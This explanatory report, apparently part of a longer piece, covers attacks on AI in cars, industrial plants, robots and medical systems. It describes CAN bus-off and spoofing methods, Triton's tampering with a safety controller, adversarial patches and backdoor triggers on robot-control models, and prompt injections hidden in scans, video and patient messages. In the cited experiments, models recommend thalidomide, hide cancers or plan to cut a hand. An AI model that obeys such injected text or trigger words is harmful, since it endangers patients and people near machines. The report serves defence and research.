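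These figures count reported flaws, so they depend on who looks for flaws and who publishes them. Basu and Staron trace a peak in 2019 to a large batch of flaws in Qualcomm chips. The newer study also found that chip makers differ in how openly they report flaws, so a fall in reports does not prove that chips have become safer. In the 2025 study, the broad category of external applications covers software for car rental, dealerships, parking and insurance. Many flaws in such software could expose customer records but could never be used to move a car.

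Öz reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period of the newer study appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The researchers also scanned 20 open-source projects connected with automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made code that developers build into their own programs. Some of these libraries appeared in several projects, so one flaw could affect several products. But the 20 projects may not be typical of the industry, and a program that contains a vulnerable library doesn't always use the faulty part.

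### A new network with old weaknesses

Once inside the car, an attacker has to work through the controller area network (CAN), which cars have used for decades to carry messages between their computers. In classic CAN, a message has a label for its content, such as wheel speed, but nothing that proves who sent it. Unless the manufacturer has added such proof, an intruder who controls any computer on the network can imitate the others. They could trigger emergency braking by sending the message the camera computer uses to request it, without having to fool its neural network.

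An intruder can also exploit CAN's protection against faults. A broken computer could block the network with garbled messages, so each computer keeps an error count. A failed transmission adds 8, a successful one subtracts 1, and a computer whose count passes 255 disconnects itself. An intruder who garbles a healthy computer's messages can therefore force it off the network with 32 failures in a row, since 32 × 8 = 256. If the intruder does this to the camera computer, the car loses automatic emergency braking even though the camera and the brakes both work.

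Newer vehicles need to move more data, so the industry has developed CAN XL, a faster version of CAN that experts expect to become the main network for driver assistance. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven previously unknown flaws in it. The researchers formally analyzed the standard's rules, confirmed all seven flaws on commercial CAN XL hardware, and demonstrated attacks on a test rig that imitates a vehicle's network. CAN XL's core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions.

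An intruder could use the flaws to replace messages, take a chosen computer offline or send different information to different computers. Sending different information could defeat a safety check. Suppose one computer controls the brakes, another monitors its decisions, and both rely on the same camera message. If the intruder can send "road clear" to one and "pedestrian ahead" to the other, the monitor is no longer checking the decision that the first computer made.

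To exploit any of the seven flaws, an attacker must already control a computer on the car's internal network, so the flaws make a successful break-in worse but not more likely. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar attacks on classic CAN. The researchers proposed changes to the standard and recommended message authentication, in which the sender attaches a code that only someone with a secret key can calculate. Authentication would stop the infotainment system from posing as the camera, but an intruder could still try to force the camera computer offline.

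Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so a correction is much easier now than it will be once the standard is in the hardware of millions of cars. One company has already released a fix for its device.

### What AI adds for an attacker

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use agentic frameworks, which are programs in which a language model runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose what to try next. Developers built these frameworks for security tests, but criminals now combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

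Artex has attracted more attention than any other framework. In a November alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that some intrusions with Artex took less than three hours from choosing the target to gaining administrator access. People with minimal technical skill can use it against many targets at once. The alert lists manufacturing and healthcare among the affected sectors. Artex's developer withdrew the code from public release in October, but copies still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet.

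The FBI then warned on 5 December of AI-assisted campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. Persistence still matters, because an intruder has to succeed only once. If the chance of getting into each system is 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, someone who tries 20 by hand has a 2 per cent chance of getting into at least one. A framework that tries 2,000 has an 86 per cent chance, although it is no better than the person at attacking any one of them. Attackers also become less selective when an attempt costs almost nothing. They may well spend a few pounds of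 computing time on a small supplier of parking apps that may never have justified a week of a skilled criminal's work.

The attacks the FBI singles out were on office systems. In one, criminals stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected organisations. Attackers could reach a carmaker through its suppliers in the same way, and the apps and cloud services around a car run on the same web technology as a bank. AI therefore probably helps attackers most with breaking into these outer systems. To get from there to the brakes, an attacker generally needs a car or spare parts to test on, which take money and time with or without AI.

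The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, predicts that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed and scale. Criminals could, however, make money by immobilising a fleet and demanding a ransom, and immobilising parked cars is much easier than taking over their steering.

According to the NCSC, good security practice can prevent nearly every attack it has seen. The frameworks also make so many attempts that they are easy to detect for now. This is encouraging for a carmaker's servers, since changing default passwords and protecting web services are familiar jobs. But good practice also includes installing security fixes promptly, which is much harder for a car than for a server.

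### Why long-lived products suffer most

Several organizations may have to act before a flaw in a car is fixed. If the flaw is in a chip's software, the chip maker corrects it, the supplier of the control unit adds the correction to its own software, and the carmaker tests the result in every affected model. If the update changes something that an authority examined when it approved the design, the carmaker may need a new approval. Then the owner has to accept the update or visit a garage. Fixes for patient monitors in hospitals and machine controllers in factories are subject to similar delays.

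*An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues) identified critical modules of automotive chip software where flaws took a long time to fix. Attackers can use this delay. Once a fix is public, they can compare the old version of a library with the corrected one to find the flaw, then look for products that still contain the old version.

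Suppose a carmaker delivers fixes 60 days after a flaw becomes public, and attackers used to need 60 days to develop a working attack, so the fixes arrived just in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, customers are exposed for 58 days, even though the carmaker is no slower than before. An abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference, describes a need to deploy updates in hours rather than months.

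Age makes this worse. If a car stays on the road for 18 years but receives updates for only 10, any flaws discovered in its last eight years go unfixed. Much of the software is old even in cars that still receive updates. *Cyber Risks in Automotive Software*, published by Cybellum, which sells security products to carmakers, reports that 24 per cent of automotive software elements were at least ten years old.

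Cars that don't get updates depend on their design for protection. Basu advises manufacturers to keep driving systems strictly separate from infotainment and other connected systems. Good separation protects the driving systems even if nobody fixes a flaw in the radio, but engineers can rarely add it after the car has left the factory.

### Signing keys that grow weaker

The signature that protects a car's updates can also age. Many products use RSA signatures, which depend on a large number n, the product of two secret prime numbers p and q. The car stores n and a second public number, e. The manufacturer keeps a secret number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To sign an update, the manufacturer reduces it to a short fingerprint h and calculates

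s = hᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The car calculates sᵉ mod n and installs the update only if the result is h.

With p = 3 and q = 11, n is 33. If e is 3, then d can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves 1 when divided by 20. For a fingerprint of 4, the signature is 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the car calculates 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the fingerprint. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11, calculate d and sign whatever they like. Real keys are safe only because their n is too large to factor.

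From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Weis said many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys.

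The usual formula for the difficulty of factoring supports this. By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit number, an amount of work within reach of a state or a large company. A 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit number. These records therefore pose little threat to manufacturers that use 2,048-bit keys, since they came from better use of hardware and not from a new mathematical method.

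The manufacturer of a product designed in 2010 with a 1,024-bit key may be unable to replace that key. Engineers often store the key for checking signatures in memory that nobody can overwrite, so that an intruder can't substitute their own. If every car in a model range uses the same key, someone who factors it can sign false updates for all of them. They would still have to deliver the updates, through the manufacturer's server or by hand, but the cars would no longer reject them.

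### Faster fixes and their risks

Defenders also use AI to search for flaws. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many infotainment systems use, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of flaws. That is compatible with the NCSC's warning three weeks later, which involved attackers using familiar weaknesses. The lack of a matching rise also suggests that defenders still had some time to install the fixes.

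It is less certain that defenders can use AI. In September, Martin (2026) relayed the view of another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose tool crashes a server can move on to the next one, but a mistake by a carmaker's tool may disable its customers' brakes.

Automatic responses carry the same risk. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically. That can mean disconnecting an infected office laptop within seconds, but disconnecting a car's steering computer at motorway speed would be more dangerous than many attacks. An automatic response in a moving car must therefore leave the driver able to stop it.

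Rushed fixes can cause new failures. A series of outages in mid-November 2026 affected Microsoft 365, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and others. The Associated Press reported, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found and that this can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such work.

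A staged release only partly solves this problem for a carmaker. Suppose an update causes a braking fault in 1 of every 10,000 cars. If the manufacturer sends it to 1,000 cars first, the chance that any of them has the fault is under 10 per cent. With 10,000 cars the chance is 63 per cent, but by then one car on average has faulty brakes. Because a small first stage catches common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, the manufacturer still has to test thoroughly beforehand, which takes time.

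As flaws move towards apps and cloud services, some of them become easier to fix. A manufacturer can correct its own server once, often on the same day, and protect every connected car without changing the software in any of them. It can also switch off a vulnerable remote function at the server, such as remote start, for a few weeks while engineers prepare a permanent fix for the cars and check that it doesn't affect the brakes.

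## What happens when AI in robots and industrial machinery is attacked?

In a well-protected factory, an attack on the AI is more likely to halt production or spoil goods than to injure anyone. Unlike a car on a motorway, a factory machine can usually be stopped safely, and a separate safety controller can do this when something goes wrong. But attackers broke into such a controller at a refinery in 2017, and even an intact one can't detect whether a robot is doing the right job.

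### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the equipment at the bottom to the head office at the top. CISA and its partner agencies use it to show where plants use AI or might soon do so. For example, a chemical company might heat a liquid in a tank to 70 degrees.

Level 0 contains the thermometer, the heater and other devices in direct contact with the process. If an attacker makes the thermometer read 20 degrees too low, every system above it receives the false figure, and the liquid reaches 90 degrees. If nobody notices for months, the false readings also end up in the data used to train AI.

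The programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at level 1 are small computers that switch the heater on and off. Some newer ones run small trained models, for example to spot unusual readings. An attacker who takes over a PLC can command the heater directly, so they don't need to fool the model.

The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) describes a flaw in CODESYS Control, software that many manufacturers build into their PLCs. Anyone who can reach the interface that engineers use to program the controller can run their own code on it. In early December, 13 of the 26 affected products had a fix, and the other 13 were due to get one later that month. The security company Limes Security used the flaw to run code on several systems in the laboratory, including a physical Schneider Electric controller, but there were no known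 real-world attacks.

At level 2, operators supervise the process on screens and use models to detect early signs of a fault. An attacker can hide a real fault or trigger false alarms. Even without an attack, most alarms can be false because real faults are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 readings come from a real fault, and the model catches 99 per cent of these but also raises an alarm for 1 per cent of normal readings. That gives 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9 per cent of alarms are real. An attacker who adds another 1,000 false alarms reduces this to under 5 per cent, and operators may stop taking alarms seriously.

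Level 3 covers the whole site, and models at this level use stored data to predict when equipment will need maintenance. In CISA's worked example, a model gives 30 days' warning of a generator failure, and the risk is that a wrong prediction leads the company to replace parts too early. An attacker would probably prefer the opposite error, in which a worn bearing looks healthy until it breaks.

Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where companies typically use language models and AI agents. An attacker here can't normally move a machine, but can steal network diagrams and safety documents that help with an attack on the lower levels. The business levels are usually the easiest to reach from the internet, so an AI system there that can write to the controllers lets an intruder bypass everything in between.

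### The controller that stops the machine

A safety controller is a kind of PLC that checks for a dangerous temperature, pressure or movement and shuts the equipment down if it detects one. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that the safety controller works independently of the normal controls and stops them from continuing when it acts. If it loses power or its processors fail, it can put its outputs into a safe state.

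Schneider Electric's Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on each output. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. Voting protects against an electrical fault in one processor, but not against someone who changes the program, because all three then produce the same wrong output.

### Triton

According to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and his accomplices hacked a refinery outside the US between May and September 2017. They allegedly installed malware, known as Triton or Trisis, on the refinery's Schneider Electric safety system. They had allegedly designed the malware to let the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal.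 These are only allegations, but the technical analysis supports the account of what the software was for.

The attackers first needed a computer in the plant that could communicate with the safety controller. On that computer they ran a program disguised as Triconex software for analysing the controller's logs. According to Dragos, the program found the right place in the controller's memory, wrote a short piece of starting code there, checked that this had worked and then uploaded new logic. The controller has a physical key switch that blocks such changes in the "run" position, but at the refinery the switch was set to "program".

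Triton caused a fault and the safety system shut the refinery down twice, so the controller failed safely even while attackers were tampering with it. The refinery was also lucky, because attackers who avoided causing a fault could have disabled the protection unnoticed.

Causing a shutdown is much easier than causing an explosion. To shut a plant down, an attacker only has to make the safety system behave oddly enough that operators no longer trust it. To cause physical damage, Dragos explains, an attacker has to know where in the process losing the safety function would lead to a disaster that no relief valve or other physical safeguard would prevent. Each safety system is set up for one plant, so the attacker has to repeat this work at the next. The group behind Triton was patient enough to spend almost a year in a second facility's network before it reached the computer used to program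 the safety system, according to FireEye findings relayed by CERT-EU (2019).

The products affected by the CODESYS flaw include a version for safety controllers, although nobody has shown that the flaw can defeat a certified safety function. A flaw in software that many makers share could let an attacker into many plants, but it wouldn't reveal what each controller protects, so the attacker could fairly easily repeat a shutdown across plants but not an explosion.

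### Robots that strangers can steer

Mobile robots are often easier to break into than refineries. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found two ways to take full control of the computer that moves the G1 EDU, a Chinese humanoid robot. One starts over Bluetooth, where the robot accepted a first message from any nearby device without pairing. Laflamme then needed that robot's secret key, which Unitree's cloud service gave to anyone with an account without checking who owned the robot. He then used a programming error in the Wi-Fi set-up to take control.

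A hacked G1 could spread the attack to another G1 nearby, although Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room. Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before he published his findings. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that an update released in September reportedly blocks the attack.

A year earlier, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had described another Bluetooth weakness in the G1 that also affected four other Unitree models. Yet *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gave the G1 a B+ for security, partly because one layer of its encryption had withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. These findings can both be right, because good encryption of the robot's files is little help if the Bluetooth set-up gives an attacker access.

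The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity agency, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi can watch through its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw lets an intruder disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. An operator whose only stop button is in the app then can't stop the robot. As of July 2026, INCIBE had reported no fix.

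A database launched on 2 December suggests that these cases are not unusual. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, built it with VicOne, a vehicle and robot security company. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 167 of its 255 robot flaws over a network, without a login or any action by the user. Only half of the 255 had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 per cent of flaws in AI software. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but this is its own assessment, not a count of attacks. Security also differs between makers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) notes that people in the field widely treat Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark for four-legged robots.

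### Fooling the model that moves the arm

Researchers have also attacked robots through what they see and read. Many of these experiments involve a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes a camera picture and an instruction such as "put the bread in the basket" and works out the robot's next movement:

aₜ = f(xₜ, l)

Here xₜ is the picture at step t, l is the instruction and aₜ is the movement. Each movement changes the next picture, so an early mistake can lead to further ones.

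*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sees only the first few steps of a task, then places one printed patch in the robot's view. In simulation, the robot failed in about 72 to 90 per cent of runs, with 1,000 runs for each of four groups of tasks. On a real ROKAE arm, the patch cut the success rate from 72 to 12 per cent in one comparison and from 58 to 8 per cent in another. The attacker needed some information from inside the model to design the patch.

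*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches that look more natural. In simulation they made the robot fail every time when the attacker had full access to the model. Without that access, the robot failed 86.0 and 79.3 per cent of the time in two versions of the test. But it also failed 23.5 per cent of the time with no patch at all, and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary one. If f₀ is the failure rate without an attack and f₁ the rate with it, the share of otherwise successful tasks that the attack ruins is

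(f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

provided that the attack never rescues a task that would have failed.

| Test | Failures with no patch | Failures with patch | Otherwise successful tasks ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ordinary patch | 23.5% | 39.5% | 21% |
| Simulation, adversarial patch, no access to the model | 23.5% | 79.3–86.0% | 73–82% |
| Real ROKAE arm, first comparison | 28% | 88% | 83% |
| Real ROKAE arm, second comparison | 42% | 92% | 86% |

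The attacks clearly work, but an arm that fails a quarter of its tasks even without an attack is too unreliable for factory use. These results are for a technology still in development, and more reliable models may also be harder to fool.

Other hardware tests had lower success rates. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports 200 trials on a real Franka arm, in which a published adversarial attack succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time and two backdoor attacks succeeded 20 and 50 per cent of the time. All three did worse than in simulation. The 50 per cent rate is more worrying than it looks because the arm had to carry out a whole sequence chosen by the attacker, such as picking up fried chicken and putting it in the rubbish bin, which a fumbling robot would hardly ever do by chance.

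Using more cameras doesn't necessarily protect a robot from attack. In simulated tests for *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object reduced two models' success rates by 14.3 to 18.6 per cent when one camera could see it, and by 31.2 to 39.9 per cent when three could. The cameras on the robot's wrists were more vulnerable than the one overhead, probably because the models depend on them more.

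An attack that only makes a robot fail its task is often harmless. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a real Franka arm stopped moving when a printed patch was in its view and carried on when the patch was removed. Other demonstrations were more alarming. *MuTRAP* (2025) put a backdoor in a language model that plans a robot's actions. When a real UR5e arm was told to "serve apple herical", where "herical" was the trigger word, the model produced a plan in which the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a knife and cut a hand. At a security conference in Taiwan, VicOne's researchers showed a robot dog a flyer with words about combat printed in bold, and it threw a punch instead of making a heart gesture, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*.

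These two demonstrations prove that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites a 100 per cent success rate for RoboPAIR, an earlier method of bypassing a language model's safety rules, on Unitree's Go2 robot dog. Patel (2026) reports in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that the MuTRAP team has developed a defence called PROTEA, which checks a plan for danger before the robot acts on it.

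### What the agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Germany and other countries published guidance with four principles. Plant operators should understand AI, consider whether they need it in the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. An operator who considers whether AI is needed may well decide that an older, simpler tool is good enough.

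The guidance also lists ten risks. Only one is mainly about attacks, in which someone manipulates data, models or software to cause wrong results or get around safety measures. The others are poor data, models that become less accurate as the plant changes, decisions nobody can explain, false alarms, legal compliance, overreliance on AI, incompatible equipment, added complexity and unreliable output. Many of these also make attacks harder to deal with. For example, engineers who can't explain a model's normal decisions will struggle to recognise manipulated ones.

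CISA recommends failsafe thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass it, to their existing safety procedures and incident plans. The fallback works only if staff can still run the plant without AI, and CISA and its partner agencies warn that people lose manual skills when they rely on it. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

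The agencies want a human to approve critical actions. This is practical for a maintenance schedule but not for each movement of a robot arm, because an arm moving at 1 metre a second travels half a metre in the half second a person needs to react.

Their advice against letting language models make safety decisions matches how they describe a plant, with these models working at the business levels, often on data exported from lower levels. A robot with a VLA model is different because the model that interprets the instruction also controls the arm, which is a level 1 job. The company can still follow the advice if something other than the model decides when the arm has to stop.

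### Is a separate safety controller enough?

A separate safety system can protect people from some hazards even when the AI has been attacked. Suppose the chemical company's safety controller has its own thermometer and cuts the heater's power at 85 degrees. It will do so whether the overheating is caused by a stuck switch, a poisoned model or an intruder in the PLC. Similarly, a laser scanner that cuts the power to a robot arm when somebody comes near will work even if a printed patch has fooled the arm's VLA model. The company can then protect people from these hazards without having to prove that the model is secure.

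The limits still have to be right for a machine under attack. If a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres a second and the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the scanner has to detect them at least 0.8 metres away. Engineers might set the detection distance to 1 metre. If an attacker makes the robot pick up a much heavier load, so that it takes 0.9 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.44 metres and reaches an arm that is still moving. Engineers can prevent this by calculating the distance from the heaviest load and highest speed the arm is physically capable of, instead of those in the work plan, but the robot then needs more space.

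A safety controller also cannot recognise an action that is wrong but within its limits. If an attacker keeps the tank at 80 degrees, the controller will not intervene, even though the heat may ruin the product. A ruined medicine could harm patients months later. A robot arm that picks up a knife and cuts someone's hand may stay within its speed limit. A scanner that keeps people out of reach would prevent the injury, but a robot that serves food has to work close to people, so the company needs other protection, such as keeping knives out of the robot's reach.

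A safety controller can't protect production, and an attacker can stop production by feeding the controller false readings that make it shut the plant down repeatedly. Each shutdown may be safe, but after enough of them the manager will be tempted to bypass the controller. Some machines also can't stop safely, such as a humanoid robot on a staircase, which could fall on someone below if it loses power.

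Finally, an attacker can target the safety controller, as in the Triton case. Many plants connect it to the same network as the normal controls because this saves wiring and lets operators see its data. Dragos recommends putting the safety controller and the computer that programs it behind a firewall that lets data out but no commands in. Engineers then have to walk to that computer to change the program, which they should rarely need to do. Newer Triconex models require both sides to prove their identity before they communicate, and no longer have the two built-in accounts that a skilled intruder could use to get in. On the older model at the refinery, turning the key to "run" would have blocked the attacker's new logic.

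## How could attacks on medical AI harm patients?

An attack on medical AI could harm a patient by causing a wrong diagnosis, a wrong dose or a delay in care. In experiments, researchers have made research models and general-purpose chatbots produce wrong diagnoses and false glucose predictions. They did not attack the AI inside authorised devices, meaning those that a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed onto the market. Health officials have linked a death to a cyberattack that delayed a blood test, but that attack did not involve AI.

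In a hospital, a doctor or nurse is usually between the model and the patient, so the harm from an attack depends largely on whether that person can tell that something is wrong.

### Scans that show the wrong thing

A CT scanner sends its images over the hospital's network to an archive, where radiologists and software open them. An intruder on that network can change a scan before anyone reads it. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them within milliseconds. The altered scans fooled three expert radiologists and a cancer-detection model. The team also intercepted and changed scans on a working hospital's network during a penetration test (an authorised trial break-in). Such changes may leave a patient's cancer untreated or lead to a needless operation.

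Many later experiments have tried to fool only the software. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (2026) tested a research model that outlines lumps in the thyroid gland. The attack needed no knowledge of the model's inner workings, only repeated queries. The study measured how well the model's outline A matched the correct outline B with the score

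D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the area of A and A ∩ B is the part that both outlines share. If both outlines cover 100 pixels, a score of 0.76 means that they share 76 of them. Changes that were hard to see reduced the average score from 0.76 to 0.47. Standard image clean-up partly reversed one kind of attack but brought no significant recovery from the other. This was a stress test, so a real intruder might do worse.

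Much smaller changes can cause errors in models that sort images into categories. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites tests in which changes of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6 per cent on CT, 23.9 per cent on mammography and 6.4 per cent on MRI. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, 0.004 is about one shade in 256.

A radiologist viewing a subtly altered scan still sees the tumour and can correct the software. But if the attacker has removed the tumour from the scan, the radiologist and the software both rely on the same false image, so the radiologist's review adds no protection. The scanner could attach a digital signature to each scan, which would expose changes made on the network but not on the scanner itself.

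### Instructions hidden in a picture

Vision-language models can describe a scan in ordinary sentences, and they also read any words in it. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used this to make models overlook cancer. They collected CT scans, photographs of skin, microscope slides and other images from 18 patients whose cancers were confirmed and clearly visible. They asked four general-purpose models to describe each image. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to the accompanying text, to the image or to the one before it. One instruction told the model to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. Some instructions were in tiny or low-contrast letters that a doctor could easily miss.

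The last column below uses the same formula as for the robot arms, to allow for cancers that the models would have missed anyway.

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Otherwise detected cancers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

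Even without an attack, the four models missed 17 to 41 per cent of obvious cancers, so none of them is fit to diagnose anyone. All four are also old. But the attacker needed access only to the image or the user's request, not to the model. Clusmann and colleagues point out that many scans reach hospitals from outside practices, sometimes on an unprotected CD. They also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first. These defences failed for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions cut the attack success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent.

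Newer models did somewhat better on surgical video. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on 100 short clips, with questions such as whether there was bleeding or whether a needle was still in view. An attacker between the camera unit and the model could write false text onto the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80 per cent of the time without an attack, 71 per cent when the text appeared only briefly at the start, and 50 per cent when it stayed throughout. Text throughout the clip reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 65 to 24 per cent.

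Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes flagged that the text did not match the video. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably protect them, because the false text also changed the steps. Under attack, GPT-o4-mini-high's assessment of blood flow was correct in only 37 per cent of cases, so a surgeon who checked its reasoning would often have read a consistent but false account. The surgeon can see the same video and is unlikely to miss heavy bleeding because a model missed it. A model that counts needles and sponges is more worrying, because staff might come to trust its count and leave a needle or sponge inside the patient.

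### False medical advice

A patient who asks a chatbot for medical advice often has no second source to check it against. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes 216 simulated conversations with three small commercial models. In half of them, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message. The models gave the unsafe advice the attacker wanted in 94.4 per cent of these conversations and 3.7 per cent of the others.

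The team also simulated malicious code in the user's browser that changed the message before it reached one of three leading models of 2025. The supposed patient was pregnant and had nausea, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five conversations, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of them recommended it without the attack. Five conversations per model are enough to show that the weakness existed, but too few to estimate reliably how often an attack would work.

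Many medical chatbots look up documents before they answer, and an attacker who hides an instruction in one of those documents may not need access to the user's browser. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, published 9,697 test cases that include instructions hidden in this way. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) describes this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that look things up or act as agents.

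Data poisoning works earlier, while the model is still learning. In January 2025, Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and others at New York University published an experiment on this in *Nature Medicine*. They added AI-written medical misinformation to The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words:

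10⁶ / 10¹¹ = 0.00001, or 0.001 per cent

About 2,000 false articles in its training text were enough to make a research model produce 4.8 per cent more harmful content. The effect is modest, but NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that the standard medical tests for language models failed to detect it. An attacker would need only a website, since false articles can be hidden in code that visitors never see but that programs collecting training text still copy.

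The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, so about 81 of every 1,000 harmful statements would still get through.

An attacker who can change the finished model can be much more precise. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) altered 1.1 per cent of a model's stored numbers to insert chosen false facts, and the model performed as well as before on other medical tasks.

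Insiders could also poison the training data of models that read scans. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 security studies, found that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough for a backdoor, however large the training set. If training goes through the data five times, it uses 250 poisoned images a total of 1,250 times, and a million clean images do little to erase a pattern that appears only in the poisoned ones. A radiology technician could add 250 poisoned images during ordinary work. Many of the underlying experiments used everyday photographs instead of medical images, so the number needed may differ for a real hospital model.

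### A wrong dose of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose. A sensor on the body measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone by Bluetooth. A model predicts the glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead, the app calculates a dose, and in some systems a pump delivers it automatically. The main danger is an overdose. *GlucOS* (2024) notes that nobody can remove insulin from the body after delivery.

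A simplified formula for the dose is

dose = (G − T) / C

where G is the glucose level, T is the target and C is how far one unit of insulin lowers the level. Suppose a woman's level is 70 milligrams per decilitre, her target is 110 and one unit lowers her level by 50. She needs no insulin. If an attacker changes the reading to 250, the formula gives 2.8 units, enough to lower her level by 140 when she has only 70. She could lose consciousness and die.

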